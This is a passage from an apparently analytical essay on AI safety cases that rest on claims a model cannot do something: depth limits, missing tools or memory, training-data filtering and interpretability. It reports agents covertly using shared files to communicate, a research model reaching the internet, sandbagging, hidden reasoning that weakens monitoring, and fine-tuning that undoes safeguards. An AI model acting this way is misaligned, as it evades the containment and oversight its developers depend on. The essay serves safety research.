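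The comparison with GPT-4 also does not show how much Astra changed from the model before it. OpenAI's later models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If so, Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

Greenblatt raised a different objection, that Pachocki's statement would also be true of a model with an adjustable number of loops, currently set low. In an ordinary transformer, the developer fixes the number of layers before training, and adding more means training again. In a looped one, a developer might increase the number of loops after release with little or no fine-tuning. The property in the first premise would then be a setting, and the third premise would depend on the developer's promise not to change it. Greenblatt asked whether OpenAI could readily run Astra at a much greater depth, and whether the design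 makes it natural to increase depth in later models.

Research on smaller models gives no clear answer to the second question. Anthropic's Fable model wrote the post's summary of the literature, and the post's author had not read most of the papers. According to the summary, Huginn, a 2025 model with 3.5 billion weights, trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64 when tested. Later and larger models used fewer. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest so far at 20 billion weights, used two. In another study, small looped models got worse at three to six loops and failed completely at nine. If that pattern holds for much larger models, developers have little reason to use hundreds of loops, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

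Limiting the number of loops is also not always enough. To avoid repeating work, a transformer stores the keys and values it has calculated for earlier tokens in a cache. Normally each layer reads only what the same layer stored, so results from later layers can't reach earlier ones. A looped model can save memory by letting different loops share one cache. The first loop on a new token may then read what the last loop stored for the previous token, which carries a result from the top of the network back to the bottom without writing it out as a word. Four loops per token over 1,000 tokens could form a chain of up to 4,000 loops. Sheffield and colleagues note that the paper that introduced Huginn proposes this kind of cache, and that depth would then grow in proportion to the length of the text.

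There is no public evidence that Astra works this way. A limit on the depth of the whole computation, read naturally, would rule it out. But in his statement, Pachocki does not say whether the depth is for one token or for an entire answer, and he does not describe the cache. To support the third premise, a developer would have to disclose both, along with the largest number of loops the model can usefully run.

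### Unwritten ability in late 2026

The AI Security Institute tests frontier models before their release, and its findings in December 2026 suggest that the amount of reasoning models can do without writing it down has grown quickly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models were weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. No model the Institute had tested earlier could solve problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

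These times are estimates of difficulty and can't be converted into a number of steps. A person may spend most of the 40 minutes on false starts that a network can explore in parallel, or on finding a method that the network has already learned. So the result shows that a pass of limited depth is enough to solve problems that take people a long time and a lot of paper, but it doesn't show that Astra exceeded any limit on its depth.

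The roughly sevenfold increase is about what the estimate for open models would predict from twice as many layers, so looping could explain it. But a model's ability to work things out without writing them down also rises when the architecture stays the same. Wang and colleagues found that this ability improves with some changes of architecture and also as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token after pretraining, and lowering it is the main purpose of pretraining. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and this ability. Pachocki has also said that chain-of-thought monitoring is getting less reliable for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture.

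A developer could therefore use the same number of layers and no loops, so the third premise would still hold, and each new model could still work out more without writing it down. The depth limit would remain true but would rule out fewer and fewer of the tasks that matter.

draganover proposes that every leading developer publish how its models' unwritten ability changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done. That would help, but unwritten ability is something evaluators have to test, and Sheffield and colleagues point out that no one has a standard way of doing so. A model may not try hard when it has to answer at once, or may be sandbagging, while heavy fine-tuning to get around this could teach it silent skills it did not have before. Depth avoids these problems because a developer can calculate it before training, which makes it useful for catching a thousandfold change in architecture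 but not for showing that a particular task is out of reach.

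## Missing inputs, memory and tools

Arguments from a missing affordance conclude that a system cannot do a task because it lacks something the task requires, such as a microphone, memory that lasts between conversations, an internet connection or a way to run code. Arguing from depth is harder because nobody knows how many steps a dangerous task needs.

Arguments from missing inputs, memory or tools are the most secure structural arguments when the system is fixed and has no connection to anything else. The bridging premise is almost true by definition, since a system without a network connection, for example, can't send a message over one. Like the circuit theorems, the premise holds whatever the weights are, but few systems in use are fixed or closed.

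### A model with no memory

A language model on its own is stateless. Answering a user does not change its weights, so nothing carries over to the next conversation unless the software supplies it as text.

Suppose a user tells the model a secret $Z$ on Monday, picked at random from $N$ equally likely possibilities, and someone asks for it on Tuesday. Let $X$ be everything the model receives on Tuesday and $Y$ its answer. If $X$ carries no information about $Z$, then neither does $Y$, so

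$$P(Y=Z)\le\frac{1}{N}$$

A model whose weights predate a randomly chosen, secret 20-digit number has at most one chance in $10^{20}$ of guessing it. This bound holds the success rate almost at zero, as a safety case requires, and it doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The circuit theorems guarantee only that a transformer eventually gets something wrong.

The bound holds only if $X$ carries no information about $Z$. A chat product with a memory feature copies saved notes into the prompt, and a user can paste in Monday's transcript. An agent (a model that software runs in a loop with tools) can save a file on Monday and read it on Tuesday. A developer can also train the next version on Monday's conversations. In all these cases the mathematics is still correct, but it no longer describes the system in use. The doubtful premises in an affordance argument are therefore that the system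 lacks the part and that it will continue to lack it.

The bound also doesn't apply to anything the model can work out again. Two copies with the same weights and similar prompts tend to reach similar decisions, so a later copy may continue a plan by arriving at it again. A plan lasting weeks usually also needs a record of progress, but a text file is enough for that, so statelessness is a poor reason to think that a model can't carry out such a plan.

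### What can stand in for a missing part

Other affordances have substitutes too, and most of them are cheap.

| Missing part | Possible substitute | What the substitute costs |
|---|---|---|
| Audio or image input | a transcript or written description | any detail that the transcript or description omits |
| Memory between sessions | notes, saved files, pasted transcripts | space in the prompt |
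| A way to run code | working through the steps in text, or a program that the user runs | many tokens, or a wait for the user |
| Internet access | a user who looks things up and passes on messages | speed |

GPT-2's prompt can hold only an eighth of a second of telephone-quality sound written out as digits, but it can hold a transcript of about five minutes of ordinary speech. The transcript leaves out tone of voice, so GPT-2 still cannot recognise an angry voice. But someone who wants help exploiting a recorded phone call mostly needs the words.

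A model that cannot run code can do long multiplication in its chain of thought, but multiplying two 20-digit numbers this way takes 400 single-digit products. It can instead write a short program and ask the user to run it. A few lines of code can print all 1,048,575 moves of a full solution to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 discs. A user can also paste in knowledge that a developer left out of the training data.

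In many of these cases a person supplies what the model lacks, so the value of the argument depends on which kind of harm it is meant to rule out. Someone misusing a chatbot will run its code and look things up for it, so missing tools do little to rule out misuse. They matter more for harm that a system might cause in pursuit of its own goals, because it may have no willing helper.

Balesni and colleagues describe one such argument about scheming, their term for covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. A developer might argue that a model cannot scheme in a particular deployment because it has nowhere to write out intermediate reasoning. The argument fails if the model can do that reasoning within its forward passes, and the AI Security Institute's results suggest that the latest models can do far more reasoning this way than earlier ones. The same weights can also be harder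 to oversee in another product. Balesni and colleagues count a model as capable of hidden scheming if it can scheme in a scratchpad that nobody monitors.

The closer a bridging premise is to a definition, the less it usually has to do with harm. For example, a system without a microphone certainly cannot record a conversation itself, but this does little to support the much bigger claim that it cannot help a blackmailer.

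### Improvements after release

Users and other companies keep improving a model's performance after its release by finding better prompts, writing better scaffolding, adding tools or fine-tuning it. Researchers call this post-deployment enhancement.

A single tool can have a large effect on a model's success at a long task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task about 12% of the time. If the same model, with its weights unchanged, also has a tool that detects a failed step so that it can try that step once more, its success rate per step rises to 99% and it completes the task about 82% of the time.

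Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much extra training compute would have raised benchmark scores by the same amount as each such technique. Most of the techniques they reviewed matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates came from published results rather than new experiments, and the models are now several generations old, so the estimates are more useful for judging how large the problem is than for deciding how much improvement to allow for in a current model.

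The gains also vary greatly between tasks. Kurtulush found that written reasoning can help a great deal in mathematics and far less elsewhere, and McFadyen and colleagues found the same for larger token allowances. A developer who added the same safety margin to every test result would be far too cautious about some abilities and not cautious enough about others.

Balesni and colleagues would let a developer estimate a model's maximum performance by extrapolating from its measured performance, using past improvements in elicitation. Buhl and colleagues similarly include a forecast of post-deployment enhancements as evidence in their sample safety case. Such forecasts are reasonable for planning, but they describe typical progress, and a claim that a model lacks a capability has to hold against the best technique anyone finds for the task.

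That safety case allows for additional training with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. A limit on fine-tuning compute does not restrict how much someone gains from fine-tuning, and by Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a typical run would use less than a tenth of the allowance.

Developers can also keep testing after release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists evaluation timetables among the features that developers' policies share, with testing after deployment as one example. Later tests can include tools that have appeared since release, but not future ones. If the budget $R$ covers the whole time a model is in use, it includes setups that nobody can test or describe at release, so post-deployment enhancement remains an open problem for inability arguments.

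When a company builds a product on someone else's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. After an update, the company no longer has the system it assessed, even if it has added nothing itself.

### When the list of affordances is wrong

Sometimes a system has an affordance that its developer believes it lacks. Balesni and colleagues warned in 2024 that an autonomous system may have acquired one without anyone intending it to.

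日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes a security evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 in which agents that were meant to be kept separate used files on a shared internal service as a message board. Nobody had given them a way to communicate. A list of what a model can access can also be wrong because of human error. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that some Anthropic models mistakenly had internet access during a phase of testing when they should have had none.

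OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company discusses the incident in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). In an earlier report, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it wrote, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet."

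The same safety case assumed that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. This premise held, as the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, although OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. A safety case that relied only on the missing connection would have had no other safeguard when that premise failed.

OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers, and frontier training now runs without internet access. Its strongest models keep testing the containment for gaps. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. Some of these changes make the premise more likely to be true, while others limit the damage if it is false.

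On October 22, three weeks after training resumed, the outside groups METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

An affordance argument is rarely enough on its own, as a rough calculation shows. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in ten million. Suppose a developer relies on a system having no internet connection, but each year there is a one-in-ten chance that it gets connected anyway. The chance that a connected system causes such an event would then have to be below one in a million. To show that, the developer needs a separate argument about what the system can do, or would do, once connected.

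### Stating the claim for the whole system

A developer who argues that a model lacks a capability because it lacks an input, memory or tool should make that claim about the whole deployed system, list the inputs, memory and tools that system has, and name who checks that the list stays accurate.

The system is often much larger than the model. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together on a mathematical problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A list of that system's inputs, memory and tools has to include the other agents and every place where they can leave messages. The sample safety case by Buhl and colleagues specifies the model's size and training, who can use it, and how an AI assistant monitors its users, but not what tools or memory the model has. It was only a sketch, but if a real safety case omitted this, reviewers could not check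 an argument that the model lacks a capability because it lacks the necessary tools or memory.

A model's access to inputs and tools also changes as it moves towards release. At OpenAI, a model in the research stage runs in isolation. Once staff start using it for their own work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI treats this as a major change in risk and then relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. A claim that the model can't do something because it is isolated no longer holds at that point, even if the weights are the same.

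Someone therefore has to decide when to check the list again. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. For released models, Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase risk. OpenAI must also consider updating the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. The requirement to respond to changes matters more than the schedule, because a customer can connect a new tool in an afternoon, but it works only if OpenAI finds out about the tool.

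Someone other than the list's writer should preferably do the checking. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outside organisations examine safety cases, and that a registry keep the approved versions so that auditors can trace changes.

For a simple customer-service chatbot, an adequate claim might read: "The deployed system, including every program it can call, cannot contact anyone except the current user. It receives only typed text, keeps nothing between sessions and cannot run code. The hosting team tests its network connections every day, and an outside auditor repeats the tests after each update." Nobody can check what users do with the chatbot's answers, so the developer needs a different argument against any harm that a willing user could carry out with them.

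## Arguments from what was left out of the training data

A developer can withhold knowledge from a model, just as it can withhold tools. The argument is that if the training data contained nothing on a subject, the model does not know that subject and cannot do tasks that require it. The argument about GPT-2 and audio relied partly on such a gap in the data. For dangerous subjects, developers have to create the gap themselves, usually by deleting whatever a filter flags in the data before training.

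Call the withheld knowledge K and the task T. The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can do T without K.
2. The filter removed everything about K, from the fine-tuning data as well as the pretraining data.
3. The model cannot infer K from the data that remained.
4. Nobody will supply K later, in the prompt or through a tool.
5. Nobody can retrain the model on K within budget R.

Therefore, the system cannot do T within R.

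This is a claim about learnability, and sandbagging cannot affect the part of the evidence that comes from inspecting the data.

### What filters miss

Pretraining data is too large for anyone to read. If 400 million documents include 400,000 about K and a filter catches 99% of those, 4,000 get through. Whether that matters depends on how little data about K a model needs to learn it. Rathi and Radford (2026) recount in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents that only occasionally contained a few words of French.

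Models trained only on text from before a certain date are a good test of filtering, because the rule is simple and leaks are easy to recognise. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of text published by 1913, mostly books. Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details, and built the tokenizer from historical text alone. The model's answers still showed some knowledge of the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both answers to long-running series, whose later volumes passed the filter because the catalogue can list a series under the year it began.

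They also asked several date-limited models about 1,744 historical events. In the table, an answer counts as correct if it gave the right year and some accurate information that was not in the question.

| Model | Training text up to | Correct on earlier events | Correct on later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

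The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because these models recall few events even from the period their data covers. TypewriterLM got about one of 1,168 later events right. If it recalls only one in sixteen of the events in its data, that one success suggests about sixteen later events got through the filter, or more if leaked events appear in fewer documents than older ones.

Talkie scored 0.0% on later events, but some later material did get into its training data. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report in *Introducing talkie* that they used a classifier to remove anachronistic documents, but the model still learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A test like the one in the table can therefore miss knowledge that a model has learned only in fragments.

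Fine-tuning can bring back what a filter removed. Levine and colleagues used Claude to teach Talkie to hold conversations, having it judge Talkie's answers and chat with it, and they acknowledge that this made Talkie's behaviour less true to 1930. Luo and colleagues avoided the problem by accepting only answers made up of words from the historical source, plus a short list of common words such as "the". A developer who filters K out of the pretraining data has to check the fine-tuning data just as carefully, especially any text that other models wrote.

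### Removing documents or single words

The main experiment on dangerous knowledge is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same architecture, but their training data was filtered differently. The filters were meant to remove biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself.

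The strong filter deleted any document with at least two terms from a list of keywords. It removed 8.42% of the documents for the main part of training and 9.36% of those for a final phase that used more specialised text. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and restored those it rated harmless, which cut the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training.

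O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtered models on WMDP-Bio, a standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, while guessing scores 25%, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version without a list of choices, in which they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer by itself. The filtered models scored at chance in that version. With the choices visible, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models given the best treatments after training. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores on subjects other than biology.

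Those results come from small models, which O'Brien and colleagues trained only until the unfiltered one passed 50% on WMDP-Bio. The tests also measure recall of facts, not the ability to carry out a project.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried training the filtered models further on documents containing deliberately false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. This often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit clues in the questions. If so, even a carefully cleaned test can overstate what a model knows.

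Deleting whole documents is crude, because a dangerous sentence may appear in an otherwise harmless article. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. A classifier labelled each token using the text on both sides of it. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, they replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

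The study's largest model had 1.8 billion weights. When trained on text with blanks in place of medical words, it predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were deleted instead, the equivalent reduction in compute was only about 30-fold. Both factors increased with model size. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, since the models in the study covered only about a hundredfold range of compute, but the model trained with blanks also scored around chance on questions from two sets of medical exams.

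The classifier achieved this despite many errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of medical tokens it finds with the share of the tokens it flags that are medical, was 0.894. If those shares were about equal, roughly one medical token in nine got through. The missed tokens were presumably mostly borderline cases that teach little medicine. An imperfect filter can therefore greatly reduce what a model learns about K, but it supports only the conclusion that the model knows as much about K as a far smaller one would, not that it knows nothing.

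### Retraining, and why unlearning is weaker

O'Brien and colleagues next tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by existing methods.

That is a small amount of training in absolute terms. Each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors. For these models, the one-tenth allowance in Buhl and colleagues' sample safety case would be 55 billion tokens, 180 times as much as these runs used. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They think the main obstacle is obtaining good data, and note that the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Data is plausibly the main obstacle for specialised or secret knowledge,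 but if a developer has only filtered public web pages, the deleted pages are usually still online.

Most earlier work tried to remove knowledge after training, an approach called unlearning. In one method, circuit breaking, developers train small additions to the network so that dangerous text no longer produces the internal vectors it used to. Another method, RMU, pushes those vectors towards a random one. According to O'Brien and colleagues, a few hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can consistently undo existing safeguards of this kind.

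One of their experiments shows why. They fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the withheld biology. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models still lacked the knowledge. The articles could not have taught the missing biology, so the models treated with circuit breaking must have had it all along. The treatment had changed how the network used the knowledge without removing it from the weights, and a little unrelated fine-tuning was enough to restore it. If a model never learned K, retraining has to build that knowledge from examples.

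By definition, a perfectly filtered model meets Google DeepMind's standard for removal, under which restoring a capability takes about as much work as creating it from nothing. The difference between suppressed and missing knowledge also helps in interpreting fine-tuning as an elicitation test, since a few demonstrations can restore a suppressed ability but cannot teach a large body of missing facts.

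Asking a model to ignore what it has learned is weaker than either method. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is indirectly linked to the question.

Rathi and Radford's results are less favourable to document filtering. They measured how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion weights, the model treated with RMU needed 13 times fewer tokens than the one trained with blanks, but only 1.5 times fewer than the one trained without medical documents. The two studies used different subjects, unlearning methods and measures of recovery, so they do not contradict each other, but the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance* may not carry over to other subjects. Filtering removes more from a larger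 model, but Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less retraining relative to their pretraining.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filter on training data controls what a model learns in training but not what it reads afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, so they could still read and apply facts they had not learned in training.

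O'Brien and colleagues point out that giving the model a search tool may add little danger, because anyone who can do that can also search without the model. This is a good argument when the answer is in one abstract, but it is weaker when an agent can read hundreds of papers and work out how their results fit together, because few people could do the same in an afternoon.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The fourth premise is therefore hard to defend for a model with public weights. A company that keeps its weights secret can control search tools and screen prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could also let only trusted users access a database of the withheld material.

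Such a company can also train a filtered model to refuse questions about K. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's model trained with blanks refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, even though the subject had been left out of its training data. Its refusals of other questions did not rise notably. They think it had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, it could not tell one withheld subject from another very well.

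### What a model can infer

The third premise, that the model cannot infer K, depends partly on whether the remaining data determines K at all. Let $Z$ be a withheld fact and $D$ everything in the training data. However capable a model is, its chance of stating $Z$ correctly without further help is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\max_{z} P(Z=z\mid D)\Big]$$

This is the success rate of someone who draws every possible conclusion from $D$ and then picks the most likely value. If $Z$ is a random password, the limit is $1/N$, the same as for a model without memory. If $Z$ is a mathematical result and $D$ contains the axioms it follows from, the limit is 1, so filtering offers no guarantee. Most scientific knowledge is between these two cases, because theory narrows down the possible results of an experiment without fully determining which one occurs.

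When the data does determine K, the premise depends on what the model can work out. Deleting every document that states K leaves documents that each state a harmless part of it. Models can usually combine two such parts in writing, as they did with the invented facts of Balesni, Korbak and Evans. Rathi and Radford also cite work by Treutlein and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris, though no training example had said so. A broader filter would remove more of the parts, but also more of the knowledge that the developer wants to keep.

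Date-limited models allow a harder test, because researchers know what people discovered after the cut-off. Levine and colleagues tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could write programs in Python, a language that appeared some sixty years later. They put a few Python functions in the prompt as examples and allowed 100 attempts at each problem. The models solved some of the problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to an example. When one prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, the model Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. The models scored far below similar models trained on the web, though their scores rose slowly with model size.

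Rediscovering modern physics proved harder. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (科技日报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a *Nature* feature, reports that the researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900. He then described to it some of the observations that led to quantum theory and relativity, along with the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta, but it mostly failed, imitating the phrasing of old texts without connecting the phenomena.

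These failures give the third premise only weak support. Both models are small, with 13 billion weights in Talkie and about 3 billion in GPT-1900, and their data is poor. In experiments by Levine and colleagues, training on old texts transcribed by conventional software was only 30% as efficient as training on texts transcribed by people. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The models may fail because they are weak reasoners in general, and a leading model with a gap in its data would not have that weakness. The successes are also uncertain, because any of them could come from later data that leaked into the training set. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard version of GPT-1900 included some data from after 1900.

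Some researchers defend the premise on principle. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models can generalise from many examples and deduce conclusions from premises, but are "structurally incapable" of the leap to new premises. Zahavy bases the argument on general relativity, which Einstein formulated with too little data to generalise from. An experiment by the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, which 科技日报 also describes, supports the same view. They gave a model many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, and it produced a different, wrong law of gravity for each system.

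Even if Zahavy is right, the limit would rarely help a safety case. Zahavy accepts that a model could plausibly do the deductive work once it had Einstein's assumptions, and most dangerous tasks require combining existing knowledge rather than creating a new theory of nature.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) proposes a stronger limit, with formal bounds meant to show when language models must fail to produce new scientific data. One of its starting points is the set of input and output pairs that have a non-zero probability in the training data. Read literally, that set does not limit what a model can write. Talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931, wrote a correct Python decoding function that no such text contained. The definition allows for a "suitable topology", which could widen the set to include things similar to the training data. The conclusion then depends on how similar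 they must be, and a set wide enough to include Talkie's function excludes very little.

Leading models have already gone well beyond decoding functions. In May 2026, AI refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made 80 years earlier. According to 科技日报, Mullainathan told *Nature* that this was real conceptual progress, although the proof combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Filtering every mention of the answer out of the training data would have removed nothing, because there were no mentions of it.

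### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text, which requires no special facts. They tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than models trained on unfiltered data.

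Skills such as finding flaws in software are harder to classify. They require some facts, but a model can practise most of what they involve on other material. To find an exploitable flaw, a model has to work out what a program does in situations the programmer did not consider, and it can learn much of how to do that from ordinary debugging.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with nearly 3 trillion weights. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the reinforcement learning environments, but kept the model's general programming skills. The company also trained a version without these cuts, so the two can be compared. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the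 version without cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, while the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%.

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 points over K3, so filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement. It doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but that would make little difference to an attacker who can try several targets. The model had evidently learned most of what it needed from the rest of its training. Inferring from the filtering that the model cannot hack would fail on the third premise and probably on the first, because many of the tasks do not seem to require the removed material.

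Moonshot did not make that argument. It said it wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, and it reported a score of 85.7% for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. A score of 81% is consistent with that more modest aim. But because the weights are public, other people can retrain the model on the missing material, and Moonshot cannot recall downloaded copies.

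The contrast between biology and hacking may exaggerate the difference between facts and skills. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models on facts, while Moonshot tested Kimi, which is more than 400 times as large, on practical tasks. The two also used different filters. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that filtering facts becomes more effective as models grow, but their largest model was less than a thousandth of Kimi's size. A larger model may also be better at inferring the facts that a filter removed. Separating these explanations would require filtering both subjects out of the same large model's training data, then testing the model on questions and practical tasks in each.

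## Arguments from examining the model's internals

Filtering the training data limits what a model can learn, but it doesn't show what the model learned from everything else. Researchers can look for that in the trained network itself. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what a network's weights and internal vectors do, and it suggests this argument:

1. Any system that can do task T contains a mechanism for T, in a form that researchers would recognise.
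2. If this network contained such a mechanism, the researchers would have found it.
3. They searched and found none.
4. Nobody will add one within budget R.

Therefore, the system cannot do T within R.

A model that deliberately underperforms on a test (sandbagging) can lower its score without removing the mechanism that produces the capability. A search of the model's internals would therefore find that mechanism even when tests miss the capability, if the search methods are good enough.

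| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result shows | Why a negative result may be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to read a piece of information from the model's internal vectors | The vectors contain the information, though the model may not use it | The information may be in a form the classifier can't read |
| Feature dictionary | Train a second network to describe each vector as a mix of a few "features", each ideally standing for one concept | The model represents the concept | The dictionary may have no entry for the concept |
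| Circuit tracing | Follow how features affect one another and the output on one prompt | One route by which the model reached its answer | The route may run through parts the method doesn't describe |
| Ablation | Remove or change a component and see what happens to the output | The output depends on that component | Another component may do the same job |

All four methods are much better at showing that a mechanism is present than at showing that it is absent. Researchers can prove that a mechanism exists by showing that it changes the output on one prompt. To prove that there is none, they have to account for everything the network does on every input, or prove that the parts they can't explain are unable to do T.

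### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

Anthropic reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, planned ahead when it wrote poetry, although the company's researchers had set out to show that it did not. Their expectation was reasonable, because training rewards a model for predicting one token at a time. The model could have written most of a line and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

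In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave a model a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it continued with a line about hunger ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". In 25 other poems, they injected the features for a word they chose, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time.

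They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned the others, or the dictionary may have lacked features for the words it planned. Someone who had looked only at those poems could easily have concluded that the model doesn't plan. In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues have since proposed much simpler ways to test for this kind of planning.

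### How much circuit tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that circuit tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They write that even in those cases they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Part of the reason is that circuit tracing describes a replacement for the model. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build this replacement by training a dictionary of features to reproduce the output of the small network in each layer, while keeping the original attention weights. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest dictionary had 30 million features and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, where zero would be a perfect copy. For an 18-layer research model, the error was 11.5%. With the dictionary in place of those small networks, the research model's top prediction for the next token matched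 the original's only half of the time, on prompts selected to exclude the easiest predictions.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add error terms to the replacement model so that its output exactly matches the original's. Nobody can interpret these terms, and sometimes they account for almost all of the recorded activity. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, and Claude refused. Nearly all of the activity recorded on the scrambled words was error, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. People trying to get around a model's safeguards often write unusual prompts like this one, so a claim that the model lacks a capability has to cover such prompts.

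Circuit tracing also takes the attention weights as given, so it does not explain how the model computes them. Given three options for the year the Second World War ended, the model correctly answered B, for 1945. The trace showed that it chose the letter attached to the correct option, but not how it recognised that option as correct. By default, a trace includes only the features active on the prompt, whereas a claim that the model lacks a capability must also cover mechanisms that other prompts would activate.

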